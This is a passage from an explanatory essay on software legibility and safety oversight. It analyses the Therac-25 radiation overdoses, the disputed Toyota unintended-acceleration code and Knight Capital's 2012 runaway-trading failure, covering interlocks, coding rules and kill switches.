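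AECL fixed the fault by setting Class3 to a constant nonzero value on each pass. The program used Class3 only as a yes-or-no flag, so it had no reason to count, but this isn't clear from the name. If the programmer had called the variable "turntable needs checking", a reader might well have wondered why the program kept adding one to it. This fits the earlier finding that developers locate defects faster when variable names are whole words, although the reader would still have had to remember how much a byte can hold to find the fault.

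### What the operators saw

When the Tyler operator turned on the beam in March 1986, the machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54". A sheet on the side of the machine described this as a "dose input 2" error, and the hospital had no other explanation. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose had been either too high or too low. According to Leveson's *Medical Devices*, an appendix to her book *Safeware*, AECL had expected to use these messages only during its own development work.

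The machine could stop in two ways. After a "treatment suspend", the operator had to reset the whole machine. After a "treatment pause", she could press the P key to continue with the same settings, up to five times in a row. Malfunction 54 caused only a pause. The display showed that the patient had received 6 of the 202 units she had requested, and she pressed P. The patient had felt a shock and was getting up to find help when the machine fired again. The operator could not see or hear him because the video monitor was unplugged and the audio monitor was broken.

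Pressing P was reasonable given what she knew. She testified that the machine often stopped, that most of the messages had nothing to do with patient safety, and that her training had left her thinking an overdose was virtually impossible. A therapist at another clinic reported an average of 40 low-dose stops on some days. Over ten such days, an operator would see 400 pauses, and each time she pressed P, the treatment would resume and nobody would come to harm. She would learn to think of a pause as a nuisance that pressing P fixed. Resetting the machine took longer and had never proved necessary.

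In *The Therac-25*, Leveson (2017) recommends making it easy to reach or keep a safe state and hard to do anything that could lead to an unsafe one. The Therac-25 instead made a dangerous action easy, because resuming after an unexplained dose error took one keystroke.

The operator needed a warning that the dose reading was unreliable, because clearer wording alone would not have corrected her understanding of what had happened. The radiation had saturated the ion chambers that measured the beam, meaning that it exceeded the range they could measure, so their reading was falsely low. Even a clearly worded message might have reported that the patient had received 6 of 202 units, and she would reasonably have continued the treatment. After the Tyler accidents, an internal memo at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, included a request for such a warning.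 Researchers have since run experiments on how to present this kind of information on operator displays.

Leveson and Turner call the interface "really a side issue", and the second Tyler accident supports them. The same operator heard a loud noise over the repaired intercom and rushed in, but the one shot was enough to kill the patient. At Yakima in 1987, each of the two shots delivered perhaps 4,000 to 5,000 rads. If the operator had stopped at the first pause, the patient would have received half the dose, but still around fifty times the 86 rads prescribed.

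The error messages mattered more for the next patient. After the first Tyler accident, nobody at the hospital knew what Malfunction 54 meant, and staff kept using the machine to treat patients for the rest of the day.

### How hospital staff found the timing fault

By then AECL had dismissed the possibility of an overdose several times. After the Marietta accident, the hospital's physicist, Tim Still, asked whether the machine could fire electrons without spreading the beam, and AECL's engineers told him it could not. After the Hamilton accident, the engineers could not reproduce the problem but suspected a fault in the switch that sensed the turntable's position. AECL redesigned that part and told hospitals that its analysis showed at least a 100,000-fold improvement. It also told the FDA that it could not be sure of the cause.

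A physicist at Yakima later wrote that, because of the claimed improvement, staff had not suspected an overdose in December 1985. When the hospital asked about the patient's burn, AECL sent two pages of technical reasons why the machine could not have caused it, and added that there had apparently been no similar cases. The company's confidence came partly from its methods. Its 1983 safety analysis excluded programming errors by assumption, and put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at 10^−11 without justifying the figure.

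After the first Tyler accident, two AECL engineers tested the machine for a day and could not produce Malfunction 54. They suggested an electrical problem, but an independent firm found none. The hospital put the machine back into service on 7 April, and the second overdose came four days later. (A wrong diagnosis also delayed the halt in Knight Capital's trading failure of 2012.)

Fritz Hager, the hospital's physicist, immediately took the machine out of use and began his own investigation with the operator, who remembered exactly what she had typed. They repeated her steps until Malfunction 54 appeared, and worked out that the error depended on how fast she edited the prescription. Hager had to practise before he could type quickly enough to produce it at will. He first measured the dose at about 804 rads. He then realised that the ion chamber was saturated, adjusted his method, and found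 that the dose was over 4,000 rads.

An AECL engineer called the next day to say that he could not reproduce the error. Hager explained that the engineer had to type faster, and AECL then produced a similar malfunction on its own machine and measured 25,000 rads.

Hager and the operator had found the trigger without access to the code. They had to rely on what the operator remembered because the machine kept no useful trace. AECL later said that the computer lacked the memory for an audit trail. An ordered record of her keystrokes and the beam settings might have revealed the mismatch after the first accident and saved the second patient. The missing trace is therefore a stronger argument for legible structure than the wording of the messages.

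### What would have stopped the harm

The Therac-20 provides something close to a natural experiment. AECL had reused some routines from it in the Therac-25, and both machines had the fault behind the Tyler accidents. At the University of Chicago, the physicist Frank Borger noticed that the fuses and breakers on his Therac-20 tripped whenever a new class of students started using it, sometimes three times a week. He found that the students' unusual ways of editing set off the same fault. Nobody was hurt, because the Therac-20's protective circuits, which worked for years without anyone understanding the program, kept the beam from turning on.

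The circuits also hid the fault. Fuses had been blowing ever since Chicago acquired the machine, but nobody connected them with the software until the Tyler accidents. Reusing the code in the Therac-25 was dangerous because the code depended on those circuits and the new machine lacked them. AECL's quality assurance manager apparently did not know that the Therac-25 contained any Therac-20 routines. AECL could have noticed the danger if it had kept a record of what each routine relied on, similar to the comments Boden wanted to explain what a procedure was for.

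AECL, the regulators and the hospitals eventually proposed many changes to the Therac-25. Some required no understanding of the program. These changes would probably have had different effects in the two kinds of accident whose cause is known.

| Change | Tyler, 1986 | Yakima, 1987 |
|---|---|---|
| Disable the key that moves the cursor up | prevents the overdose | no effect |
| Require a full reset after any dose error | makes a second shot less likely | makes a second shot less likely |
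| Cut the beam in hardware after one excessive pulse | cuts the first shot short | uncertain, with no ion chamber in the field-light position |
| Block the beam unless the turntable is in a treatment position | probably no effect, as the turntable was in one | prevents the overdose |

Four days after the second Tyler accident, AECL wrote to hospitals telling them to remove the cap from the up-arrow key and tape its switch open, but didn't explain why. The FDA objected that the letter described neither the defect nor the danger. The measure blocked one way of causing an overdose, but the operator at Yakima triggered one in a different way that didn't require that key.

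The interlocks in the last two rows are better because they respond to the dangerous condition, whatever caused it. The Hamilton clinic's consultant recommended an independent check on the turntable's position in September 1985. Canada's radiation regulator asked for one that November, and also wanted dose errors to end the treatment without letting the operator press P to continue. AECL did not install the check and only reduced the number of retries allowed from five to three. It did not announce a hardware interlock for the turntable until February 1987, after the sixth accident.

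The designer of an interlock still has to know that a strong beam is deadly without the filter, but doesn't need to know what the variable Class3 does. Hospitals could therefore add protection without AECL's source code, which the company refused to release. A clinic in Vancouver fitted an interlock that checked the beam's current, and AECL called it redundant.

AECL hired an outside consultant to inspect the most safety-critical parts of the code. He found no way for the routines that spread the beam and selected its energy to go wrong, but could not be highly confident that they were reliable. The safety report attributed his uncertainty to the complexity of the code, its extensive use of variables and a lack of time. AECL added hardware interlocks for both functions. The consultant's review is the most direct evidence that illegible code weakened oversight of the Therac-25, because a qualified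 reviewer looking for faults could not rule them out.

Even legible code might not have been enough, because the people who could have acted were not told about the accidents. US rules required manufacturers, but not hospitals, to report serious injuries. The US General Accounting Office reported in *Medical Devices* (1987) that hospital staff told manufacturers about only 51% of the problems they had with defective equipment. AECL knew about the Hamilton accident, but Hager says its staff told him in March 1986 that they knew of no overdoses. If they had told him about the earlier burns, he might have kept the machine out of service even without knowing about the magnets.

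Incident reports prevent harm only if someone acts on them. A 1990 law required hospitals to report incidents as well. GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997) found that the FDA afterwards received almost four times as many reports from manufacturers as in the previous four years, but that it still did not act on them systematically enough to give early warning of dangerous devices.

The Therac-25 was easy to make safe by stopping it, because with the beam off the patient only had to wait for treatment. In February 1987, the FDA and its Canadian counterpart had AECL advise hospitals to stop routine use, but they allowed exceptions for patients whose need for treatment outweighed the risk. An interlock is harder to design for a machine that has to keep running.

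## Toyota's throttle software and two readings of its code

Toyota introduced an electronic throttle in the 2002 Camry. In older cars, the accelerator pedal opened the throttle valve through a mechanical linkage. In the new system, sensors measured the pedal's position and a program controlled how far a motor opened the valve. The valve controls the engine's power by letting in air, so a fault in the program could in principle make the car speed up by itself. When they designed the system, Toyota's engineers also had to allow for the fact that switching off the engine on a motorway may cause a crash.

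Between 2000 and 2010, the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), received 426,911 complaints about all makes of car. According to NASA's *Technical Support to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration* (2011), 9,698 of these described unintended acceleration, and 3,054 of those involved Toyotas. Complaints rose after news coverage, but did not rise consistently when a model switched to the electronic throttle. Some of the unintended acceleration had known causes, such as floor mats that trapped the pedal, pedals that stuck, and drivers who pressed the wrong one. NHTSA asked NASA whether the electronics could explain the rest.

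### What NASA's engineers could check

The engineers concentrated on the 2005 Camry with a four-cylinder engine and studied its software from mid-April to mid-August 2010. An appendix, NASA's *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation*, describes the conditions. They worked in offices that Toyota controlled and could not take the code away. Toyota flew in specialists and answered more than 100 formal requests. The program had nearly as many comments as lines of code, but the comments were in Japanese, so the engineers relied on an interpreter and rough machine translation.

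The engineers used several tools to search the code for suspicious patterns, and inspected the warnings. They also used *model checking*, in which a tool explores every possible run of a simplified model of the program. Of six models, three passed, two showed problems that could occur only with unrealistic delays, and one was inconclusive. The engineers then simulated the control logic, analysed the timing of the tasks and tested real cars.

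NASA's engineers found no software fault that could cause unintended acceleration on its own. But NASA wrote that the absence of proof "does not vindicate the system", because no reasonable amount of testing can show that software this complex has no errors. The engineers described one scenario they could neither find in the code nor rule out. In it, the main processor opens the throttle and keeps supplying fuel and sparks, the monitoring fails to detect the problem, and the car stores no error code.

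The structure of the program made it hard to rule such things out. It had 11,528 changeable *global variables*, which any part of a program can read or alter. The flags in the first hospital pump and the shared variables in the Therac-25 were also global. To confirm that a global variable is safe, a reviewer has to check every task that uses it. NASA estimated that a thorough check would take 17 to 34 weeks, at 5 to 10 minutes for each of 9,273 variables (a narrower count). The whole software study took about 17 weeks. Toyota said it had done this check by hand, and the engineers found no discrepancies in the small sample they inspected.

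Inconsistent names made the code harder to review. One item in the program had 1,002 different names, while the name *sts_flags1* referred to 57 different items. A reviewer who searched for a name could therefore miss most of the relevant code and find a lot of unrelated code.

It is harder to say how dangerous this many global variables are. The software expert Philip Koopman testified in a later trial that the academic standard is zero and that five or ten would be acceptable in practice, according to Safety Research & Strategies (2013), a firm that investigates product safety. Jones, in *Koopman replies to concerns over Toyota UA case*, finds it plausible that more global variables mean more mix-ups, but says that most research measures a program's instructions and not its variable declarations. The objection that so many variables are hard to review is therefore better supported than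 any estimate of how many failures they cause.

### Barr's group and Task X

In September 2007, Jean Bookout's 2005 Camry crashed at the end of an exit road in Oklahoma. She was injured and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. Bookout and Schwarz's family sued Toyota, and their lawyers hired Michael Barr, a consultant on *embedded software*, the kind built into machines. Barr says in his slides for the 2013 trial, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*, that he and three colleagues had access to the code for about 18 months, in a secure room in Maryland and under confidentiality agreements. They built on NASA's work, examined several car models, and also read the code of a second chip that monitored the main processor. NASA had not received that code, and a Toyota witness testified that Toyota did not receive it from its supplier either.

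NASA believed that the car's memory could detect and correct flipped bits, and that the program kept a second copy of its critical variables. But Barr found no such error correction and no second copy of the variable that held the target throttle angle.

The program had 24 tasks, all meant to be running whenever the engine was. The trial documents call the most important one Task X to conceal its name. It turned the pedal's position into a throttle command and ran the cruise control. It contained all five of the car's fail-safe modes and was needed for most of the error codes. Barr called it the "kitchen-sink task", according to a summary of his testimony in *Automobile Safety-Critical Kit (Bookout v. Toyota Motor transcript)*.

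Because one task had so many duties, a single event could disable both the throttle control and its protection.

1. A hardware glitch or a software fault corrupts the memory. Single bits control whether each task runs, as *Toyota's killer firmware* explains, so one wrong bit can stop Task X.
2. A separate task that drives the throttle motor keeps running and obeys the last command it received.
3. The driver releases the pedal, but nothing responds, because Task X was the task that read the pedal.
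4. The fail-safe modes do not act, because they were in Task X too.

A *watchdog*, a timer that restarts the computer unless the software keeps resetting it, should have caught this. Toyota's software reset it from a routine that ran at every clock tick, so the resets could continue after other tasks had died. When testers stopped tasks one at a time, the death of 15 of the 24 tasks went undetected in at least one test. A restart would have been a good remedy, since NASA found that the main processor restarted in about a tenth of a second and that a driver would not notice.

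In one test, a Camry had its cruise control set to 68 miles an hour when Task X died. The car accelerated past 90, and for 30 seconds no fail-safe acted. The monitor chip had a check that could cut the power, but that check depended on a change at the brake pedal. If the driver was already touching the brake when the task died, she had to take her foot off it completely before the check would work, which few people would think to do in a runaway car.

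These tests are good evidence that the throttle can stick open if Task X dies, but much weaker evidence about the cause of Bookout's crash, because the testers killed the task themselves and Barr's slides do not show how often it dies in ordinary driving. Barr said he could not identify with complete certainty which software faults were responsible, and that restarting the car erased the evidence. He relied partly on ruling out other causes. Inspectors had found no mechanical problem or trapped pedal, a witness described Bookout using the brakes, and another expert thought the car should have stopped sooner if the throttle had been closed. Barr concluded that the undetected death of Task X was more likely than not the cause.

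Toyota argued that its electronics were not to blame and that Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. One of its witnesses accepted that the software had bugs, as all software does, but said the issue was whether any of them was important. In October 2013 the jury found Toyota liable and awarded $3 million in compensation. The parties settled before the jury could decide on punitive damages, and Toyota said it disagreed with the verdict.

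The verdict does not establish that software caused the crash. A civil jury decides what is more likely than not, and this one heard from experts hired by the two sides. A writer who reviewed the trial materials in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine (2016) disputed Barr's theory on technical grounds, and disclosed that several carmakers had since retained his company. Outsiders cannot easily settle the matter because the code is confidential. Safety Research & Strategies (2011) complained that NHTSA made it extremely difficult for independent experts to see how it and NASA had reached their conclusions in the official investigation.

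### What a complexity score measures

Barr also told the jury that 67 of the Camry's functions were "untestable" and that the one for the throttle angle was "unmaintainable". (A function is a named routine.) He based both labels on *cyclomatic complexity*, a measure that Thomas McCabe proposed in 1976. To calculate it, a programmer draws the code as a diagram in which each step is a point and each possible move from one step to the next is an arrow. The score is

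M = E − N + 2P,

where E is the number of arrows, N is the number of points and P is the number of separate diagrams, which is 1 for a single function. Here is a small function for a throttle:

```
1  angle = pedal position
2  if brake pressed:
3      angle = 0
4  if angle > limit:
5      angle = limit
6  send angle to motor
```

There are six points and seven arrows: 1→2, 2→3, 2→4, 3→4, 4→5, 4→6 and 5→6. So M = 7 − 6 + 2 = 3. For a function like this, the score is always the number of two-way decisions plus one.

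M counts the independent paths through the code, from which all the others can be built. People often describe it as the total number of paths, but this diagram has four, since each "if" can go either way. (One of the four can never happen, because an angle of 0 does not exceed the limit.) M is useful to testers because that many well-chosen tests are enough to exercise every branch, provided that all the paths are possible.

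A high score shows that a function contains many decisions and so takes a lot of work to test thoroughly, but not how hard it is to understand. One function that scores 101 might make 100 decisions one after another, which allows up to 2^100 paths, or about 10^30. Another might be a flat list of 101 alternatives, with only 101 paths, which a patient reviewer could check in an afternoon. The cut-off of 50, above which a function is called "untestable", is a convention.

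A routine's score also does not show whether it has a fault. In the first hospital pump, the routine for clearing an alarm scores 2 because it contains one decision, whether the pump is paused, yet this is the routine that can start the motor with the door open. Adding the missing door check would raise its score to 3. Cyclomatic complexity does not measure how routines affect each other through shared variables, which was NASA's main concern about the Camry's structure.

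### Coding rules and the faults they miss

Many companies try to keep programs legible with *coding rules*, which forbid constructions that the language allows but often mislead readers or defeat checking tools. The best-known set for cars is MISRA C, which a British motor-industry group first published in 1998. It has more than a hundred rules, including one that requires every list of alternatives to have a default, so that the program has something to do when it receives an unexpected value.

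Gerard Holzmann, a computer scientist at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory who was on NASA's Toyota team, thought that programmers ignored long lists of rules, so in *The Power of Ten* (2006) he proposed only ten for safety-critical code. Programmers should avoid jumps and *recursion* (functions that call themselves, directly or through others), give every loop a fixed limit, and claim no new memory after the program has started. They should keep each function to about a page and write an average of at least two checks per function for conditions that should never occur. They should also make variables visible to as little of the program as possible and have every function check the values it receives. The last three rules restrict macros (abbreviations that a tool expands before the program is compiled) and pointers (variables that hold the address of other data), and require programmers to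 clear every warning from their tools.

Each rule lets a reviewer take something for granted. NASA ran a tool that looked for breaches in the Camry's code.

| Rule | What a reviewer can then assume | Warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Every loop has a fixed limit | the loop will end | 59 |
| Functions fit on about a page | the whole function is in view | 200 |
| Variables have the smallest possible scope | only nearby code can change them | 8,057 |
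| Functions check the values they receive | a bad value goes no further | 1,253 |

Breaking the rule against recursion can make a program harder to check. A program keeps track of its unfinished function calls in an area of memory called the stack, and if the stack overflows, it can corrupt other data. Toyota's tool calculated that the Camry would use at most 1,688 of the 4,096 bytes available, or 41%. But the tool could not handle recursion, and the Camry's program used it in at least three places. Toyota relied on the spare room and on tests in which the computer had never restarted itself. Barr calculated that the stack could reach 94%, leaving about 246 bytes, without counting recursion. The recursion may have been harmless, as Toyota maintained, but it prevented the standard tools from confirming this.

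The total number of breaches is much less informative. NASA checked 35 MISRA rules and found 7,134 breaches, but 99% of them involved three rules about macros. Barr checked the full set and counted more than 80,000 breaches. He told the jury that breaking coding rules causes bugs, and cited a 2004 Toyota document in support.

Cathal Boogerd and Leon Moonen, then at Delft University of Technology, tested this idea in *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (2008). They took an industrial project written in C, identified the lines that programmers had changed to fix known faults, and checked whether breaches of MISRA C fell on those lines. The project broke 72 of the rules. For nine of them, between 24% and 100% of breaches fell on faulty lines, significantly more than expected by chance. For 29 other rules, no breaches fell on faulty lines. Overall, breaches and faults were negatively correlated.

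Some of the nine may be flukes, since testing 72 useless rules at the usual 5% level would produce three or four apparent successes. *Evaluating the Relation between Coding Standard Violations and Faults within and across Software Versions* (2009) compared the results with those from a larger project, where ten rules were significant predictors of where faults lay. This supports the view that a few rules are worth enforcing for the faults they catch. Boogerd and Moonen point out that enforcing all of them could even do harm, because any change to a program may introduce a new fault. On this evidence, Barr's 80,000 breaches are weak evidence of how many faults the Camry had.

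Rules are also meant to make programs easier to check, which the two studies do not test. If breaking a rule hid a rare fault from reviewers, the breach would not count against the program until somebody found the fault.

### What the driver could do

A driver can stop a car by braking, shifting to neutral or turning off the ignition, without knowing about Task X. But NASA found that some drivers don't know how to use these controls in an emergency, and pumping the brakes with the throttle wide open can use up the vacuum that assists them. NHTSA showed that a six-cylinder Camry without vacuum assist, at up to 30 miles an hour and with its throttle open to 35 degrees, could still slow down adequately if the driver pressed the brake pedal with 112 pounds of force. With the throttle fully open, holding the car takes an average of 175 pounds, according to Koopman (2014).

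Both groups saw the value of an interlock that would work no matter what had opened the throttle. In some of the Camry's fail-safe modes, pressing the brake closed the throttle, and NASA called this a broad defence against electronic, software and mechanical failures. Barr wanted the monitor chip to restart the main computer whenever the driver was braking and the throttle was not closing. He said this would have cost Toyota nothing per car, because the chip already had the necessary connections and enough memory.

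They also agreed that the car kept too little evidence. It could not record what its software was doing before an incident, and the 2005 Camry's event recorder stored no data from before a crash. Experts worked on the code for 22 months but could not show from it whether Bookout had pressed the wrong pedal. A record of the accelerator pedal, brake and throttle over the last few seconds before the crash might have shown this.

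## Knight Capital's trading failure of 2012

There is much less doubt about what went wrong at Knight Capital than about whether software caused Jean Bookout's crash, which experts still dispute. Knight was a New Jersey stockbroker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its software sent millions of unwanted orders to the stock market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. People noticed within minutes, but they misjudged the cause, and one of their attempted fixes made the problem worse.

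The fullest account of the failure is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the US stock-market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them.

### A retired routine and a reused flag

The fault was in SMARS, the program that passed Knight's orders to the market. When a customer's order (a *parent order*) arrived, SMARS sent one or more *child orders* to exchanges, depending on how many shares were available there.

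SMARS contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight stopped using in 2003. Programmers call unused code "dead code", but Power Peg could still run if an order arrived with a certain flag set to yes.

While Power Peg was in use, it counted the shares it had traded and stopped when the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counting to an earlier point in SMARS and did not test whether Power Peg still worked. The SEC describes this change only in words, but the effect was roughly as follows. The original routine worked like this:

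```
traded = 0
while traded < shares ordered:
    send a child order
    add the shares just traded to traded
```

After the change, it worked like this:

```
traded = 0
while traded < shares ordered:
    send a child order
```

The second loop never ends. A reviewer could see this from three lines of code, but nobody had much reason to read a function that Knight had retired two years earlier.

The New York Stock Exchange planned to start the Retail Liquidity Program, a new scheme for small investors' orders, on 1 August 2012. Knight wrote new code for the scheme, meant to replace Power Peg, and reused Power Peg's flag to switch the new code on. From 27 July, staff installed the code in stages on SMARS's eight servers, but a technician missed one server. No second technician checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check.

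Suppose a customer wants to buy 1,000 shares, and SMARS buys them 100 at a time.

| Stage | Updated server | Missed server |
|---|---|---|
| The order arrives with the flag set to yes | runs the new retail code | runs Power Peg |
| After 1 child order | has bought 100 shares | has bought 100 shares |
| After 10 child orders | has bought 1,000 shares and stops | has bought 1,000 shares and continues |
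| After 10,000 child orders | (already stopped) | has bought 1,000,000 shares, of which the customer wanted 1,000 |

Another part of Knight's system did register that the customers' orders were complete, but nothing passed this information to SMARS.

A reviewer of the new code would have concluded that the flag was safe, which was true on seven of the eight servers. Reading even a legible program is little help if the machine is running a different version. Reusing the flag made the mismatch dangerous, because setting it to "yes" now had a different effect on the missed server than on the updated ones. If Knight had given the new feature its own flag, the missed server would probably have ignored it, and some customers would only have missed out on the new scheme.

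### The 45 minutes

The times below come from the SEC's order, a press report quoted on Slashdot, and a New York Times analysis of trading volume described by Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*.

| Time in New York | Event |
|---|---|
| 8:01 | Knight's system starts sending staff automated emails about an error in SMARS |
| 9:30 | the market opens, after 97 of these emails |
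| 9:30–9:31 | trading on the exchange is 12% above its recent average |
| 9:32–9:33 | trading is 116% above average |
| about 9:35 | exchange officials telephone Knight |
| 9:58 | trading peaks at about six times its usual level |
| about 10:15 | the unwanted orders have stopped |

Only 212 parent orders from customers went through Power Peg. SMARS sent millions of child orders for them, which led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. That is roughly 19,000 trades for each parent order, and almost 1,500 trades a second.

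By the end, Knight held about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks. It also had a short position of about $3.15 billion in another 74, having sold shares it did not own and would have to buy back. Its own trading had helped to move the prices. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by more than 10%. Shares in Wizzard Software, which had closed at $3.50 the night before, rose above $14, according to *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (Wagner, 2012). Knight later put the loss from the fault at $461.1 million and took a further charge of $143 million for the damage to its brand and competitive position.

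### Noticing without knowing what to stop

The emails were the best chance to prevent the failure. Orders meant for trading before the market opened triggered them about an hour and a half before the harm began. Each email identified both the program at fault, SMARS, and the routine, with the error "Power Peg disabled". But Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The wording may also have been misleading, since someone who knew that Knight had retired Power Peg might have been reassured to read that it was disabled. Nobody used the emails to diagnose the problem after the market opened.

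Once trading began, senior staff saw large positions building up in what Knight called the 33 Account. This account temporarily held trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order, along with positions from other sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new positions came from or which part of the system was responsible. Their monitoring tool, PMON, did not show the limit for each account or send automatic alerts. It also fell behind when trading was heavy, so its reports that morning were inaccurate.

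According to the report quoted on Slashdot, the exchange had to call several times, and Knight's traders and supervisors struggled to find where the problem was. Two people briefed on the matter said staff looked through eight sets of software before finding the cause (Gulf News, *Knight Group trading loss linked to old software*).

In one attempt to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working correctly. This was reasonable because the trouble had started on the new code's first day, and undoing the latest change is often the quickest way to repair a system. But orders were still arriving with the flag set to yes, so those seven servers began running Power Peg too. If the servers shared the orders equally, the share of flagged orders that went wrong would have risen from one in eight to all of them. The SEC does not say when staff removed the code.

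Undoing a change is safe only if it undoes everything that depended on the change. Knight went back to the old code but kept sending orders marked for the new code. Clearing the flag on incoming orders would probably have stopped Power Peg on all eight servers, but staff would have had to know what the flag did. They could have disconnected SMARS from the market without this knowledge, but Knight had no procedures for deciding when to disconnect it. The firm relied mainly on its technology team to find the fault while the system kept trading.

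Accounts differ on who stopped the orders. The report quoted on Slashdot says the exchange decided to shut Knight off. Fortune's *Why Knight lost $440 million in 45 minutes* (2012) says Knight disabled the faulty algorithm by 10:15.

### What the market access rule already required

The SEC had adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule, in November 2010 to address this kind of danger. *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers that can trade directly on an exchange to have controls and supervisory procedures reasonably designed to limit their financial exposure. All of the rule's requirements had been in force for at least eight months when Knight's software failed.

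Under the rule, a broker must block orders that would exceed pre-set limits on its capital or a customer's credit. It must also block erroneous orders, including apparent duplicates. It must keep a written description of its controls and review them at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that the controls comply.

Knight had a limit of $2 million on the 33 Account, but had not connected it to anything that could stop orders. It had several checks on orders before they reached SMARS, but too few on the orders it sent out. One check restricted the price of an order to within 9.5% of the best price in the market, but it did not apply to the 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened, to take part in the opening auction. The SEC suggested a simpler check, comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those entering it. In the example of the 1,000 shares, such a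 check could have blocked the eleventh child order.

Knight's compliance staff assessed the firm's controls in 2011, mostly by listing the existing ones and confirming that they worked. They did not consider what would happen if SMARS itself malfunctioned. Their written description of the controls was so incomplete that later reviewers had to spend considerable time correcting it before they could evaluate the controls. This was also a legibility problem, though in the safeguards rather than the code. In March 2012 the chief executive certified only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, and did not notice the drafting error.

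Knight had also received a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data to quote prices in the real market, which cost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but did not ask whether it could stop erroneous orders from other systems. It agreed to pay $12 million to settle the SEC's charges over the 2012 failure. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

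### Stopping trades without a diagnosis

A *kill switch* is a control that immediately stops a firm's trading. A person can operate it, or it can act automatically when the firm reaches a pre-set limit. The automatic kind does the same job as the hardware interlocks missing from the Therac-25. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies of one trading group.

Knight built up $6.65 billion in unwanted positions over 45 minutes, counting both the shares it held and the shares it owed, or about $2.5 million a second. At this average pace, an automatic limit of $500 million for the whole firm would have stopped trading after about 200 seconds. If losses grew in proportion to the positions, Knight would then have lost about $35 million instead of $460 million. The real positions did not grow steadily, but the calculation suggests that even a generous limit could have prevented most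 of the harm. The $2 million limit on the 33 Account would have stopped trading within a second, though a limit that low might also have interrupted ordinary trading.

In a September 2012 letter to the SEC, the Industry Working Group's *File No. 4-652; SEC Technology and Trading Roundtable* (2012), exchanges and other market bodies proposed automatic limits on a firm's exposure. Their measure adds up the size of the firm's net position in each stock, whether the firm has bought or sold. A firm that holds $600 of one stock and owes $400 of another has an exposure of $1,000. Subtracting what a firm owes from what it holds would have put Knight's exposure at $350 million, about a twentieth of the true figure.

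Under the proposal, an exchange would send alerts as a firm approached its limit. The firm could find out why and, if appropriate, raise the limit. If it went over, the exchange would shut down the firm's trading session and restart it only after an authorised person at the firm had confirmed by voice. One weakness is that each exchange would see only its own trades, so a firm could build up a large total without reaching the limit at any one exchange. The group also suggested looking into a control at the clearing agencies, which see trades from every exchange.

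Exchanges already had circuit breakers, which pause trading in a stock after a sharp change in price. The working group said these didn't stop Knight because prices didn't move far enough to trigger them, although trading volume was abnormal. This was true of most of the stocks but not of Wizzard. Knight also could not rely on cancelling the trades afterwards. The exchange found irregular trading in 148 stocks but undid trades in only six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big losses from trading glitch send Knight Capital shares plunging*.

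### The price of a wrong halt

Stopping a broker has its own risks. Knight was a *market maker*, a firm that stands ready to buy and sell so that others can trade when they want to. Fortune's *Why Knight won't be the only one* (2012) explains that many high-speed traders can stop trading as soon as they sense trouble, but market makers have to stay open unless there is a major error. If a large market maker stops by mistake, its customers have to send their orders elsewhere, and prices may become less stable.

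At an SEC meeting in October 2012, Lou Steinberg, the chief technology officer of the broker TD Ameritrade, said that an automatic switch that shut his firm off could destabilise the market, and that in some cases people should talk first, as BusinessTech reported in *Glitch kill-switches aren't a "big red easy button"* (2012). Mary Schapiro, who chaired the SEC, said that a firm's decision to stop processing orders was not purely commercial, because it affected confidence in the whole market. Panellists agreed on having kill switches but not on how to design them. Schapiro asked whether a "blunter but simpler" tool might be better than one that adjusted to conditions, according to *SEC Roundtable on Market Technology*, a summary by the securities industry trade body SIFMA.

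Steinberg's worry is a good reason to choose limits carefully, but the Knight case casts some doubt on his preference for discussion. Exchange officials and Knight's staff were talking within about five minutes, yet the orders continued for another forty. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute. Suppose, for illustration, that a mistaken halt costs a firm $5 million. A switch that acted ten minutes sooner in a failure like Knight's would save enough to pay for about twenty mistaken halts. This estimate leaves out the cost to other market participants, which nobody seems to have measured.

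A halted trading firm is also in a less safe state than a radiation machine with its beam off. When the orders stopped, Knight still held billions of dollars' worth of unwanted positions, which could lose more money if prices moved. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues report that Goldman Sachs agreed to buy, at a discount, the shares Knight had accumulated. A late halt therefore allows more damage and leaves more to clear up afterwards.

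### Current rules

The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have a kill switch that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders at every trading venue they are connected to. The EU's markets regulator, ESMA, explained in *Kill functionality* (2017) that a firm can use a combination of switches and procedures instead of a single button, as long as one decision is enough to withdraw all the orders.

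Such a switch would not have been enough at Knight if it had only cancelled orders already sent. It could not have reversed the completed trades, and Power Peg would have kept sending new orders. A firm also needs to stop the program that sends the orders, or check each order before it leaves. The EU puts some of this responsibility on trading venues. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) requires them to limit how many orders each member can send per second and to have their own pre-trade controls. National supervisors still diverged on several matters, including pre-trade controls and testing, so ESMA (2026) published guidance for them in February 2026.

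US brokers must still comply with the market access rule. *Market Access Rule*, from FINRA, the body that oversees them, describes firms that set unreasonable capital limits or left some types of order out of their price controls. Other firms relied on limits supplied by exchanges or outside vendors without understanding how they worked, so they may find out what those limits do only when something goes wrong.

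## Showing operators what a running system is doing

Knight's staff had plenty of information about the failure but removed the wrong code because they did not understand how the parts of the system worked together. Many operators have this problem, and it tends to get worse as automation improves.

### The work that automation leaves behind

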